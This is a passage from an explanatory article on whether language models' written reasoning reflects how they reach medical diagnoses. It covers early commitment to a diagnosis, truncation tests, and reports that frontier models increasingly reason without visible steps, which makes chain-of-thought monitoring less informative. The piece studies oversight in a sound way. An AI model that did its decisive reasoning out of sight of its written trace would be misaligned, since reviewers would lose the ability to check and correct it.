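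In 75 of these unfinished texts, the model had already explicitly chosen a diagnosis, with a phrase such as "let's stick with". When the researchers made it stop reasoning and answer, it gave that diagnosis in 67 of the 75 cases (89%). It had selected the same diagnosis at least twice near the end of 35 of the 75 texts, compared with 15 of the 340 texts that had led to a usable answer.

The 89% figure suggests early commitment but doesn't show when the model committed, because the researchers used the last diagnosis it had selected, which could have come just before it ran out of space. They also looked for when a model selected the same diagnosis a second time. This happened in 91 of the 434 cases, typically only after the model had written about 1,270 tokens, and the diagnosis matched the final answer in 84 of those 91.

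Later reasoning still made some difference. The cases came in 217 pairs of similar patients with different diagnoses, and a pair counted as correct only if the model got both patients right. Taking the diagnosis at its second selection gave 122 correct pairs, taking the last selection gave 129, and having the model finish its answer gave 138. In one case, the model had settled on juvenile arthritis but correctly changed its final answer to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer.

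The study analyzes saved text without changing it, so it can't establish whether the reasoning before a diagnosis produced that diagnosis. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used a stronger test on other tasks, in which they cut off the reasoning at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives its final diagnosis even when the text stops before the first comparison between diseases, that comparison wasn't needed to reach the diagnosis.

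### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text.

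When a problem is too hard for a model to solve in its internal states alone, the intermediate results it writes down probably affect the answer. As models become able to solve harder problems internally, fewer diagnoses will require these written results. The written reasoning might still be accurate, but the diagnosis would no longer depend on its accuracy.

A model may consider a diagnosis before naming it in its written reasoning. Reviewers who check the text for anchoring or premature closure may therefore miss errors that occurred before the model wrote anything, or fault it for ignoring a disease it had already considered and rejected.

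It also makes results from older models harder to apply to current ones. Most of the models in these faithfulness tests date from 2025 or earlier. A newer model might mention more of the hints it follows but depend less on the rest of its written reasoning, so researchers would have to test the two separately.

For each case, researchers could first check whether a model reaches the same diagnosis when they prevent it from writing any reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found that telling a model not to write its reasoning isn't enough to prevent it. If the diagnosis changes, researchers could edit individual steps in the written reasoning to find out which ones affect the diagnosis. If it stays the same, the written reasoning can't show how the model reached it, and they would need to examine the model's internal states.
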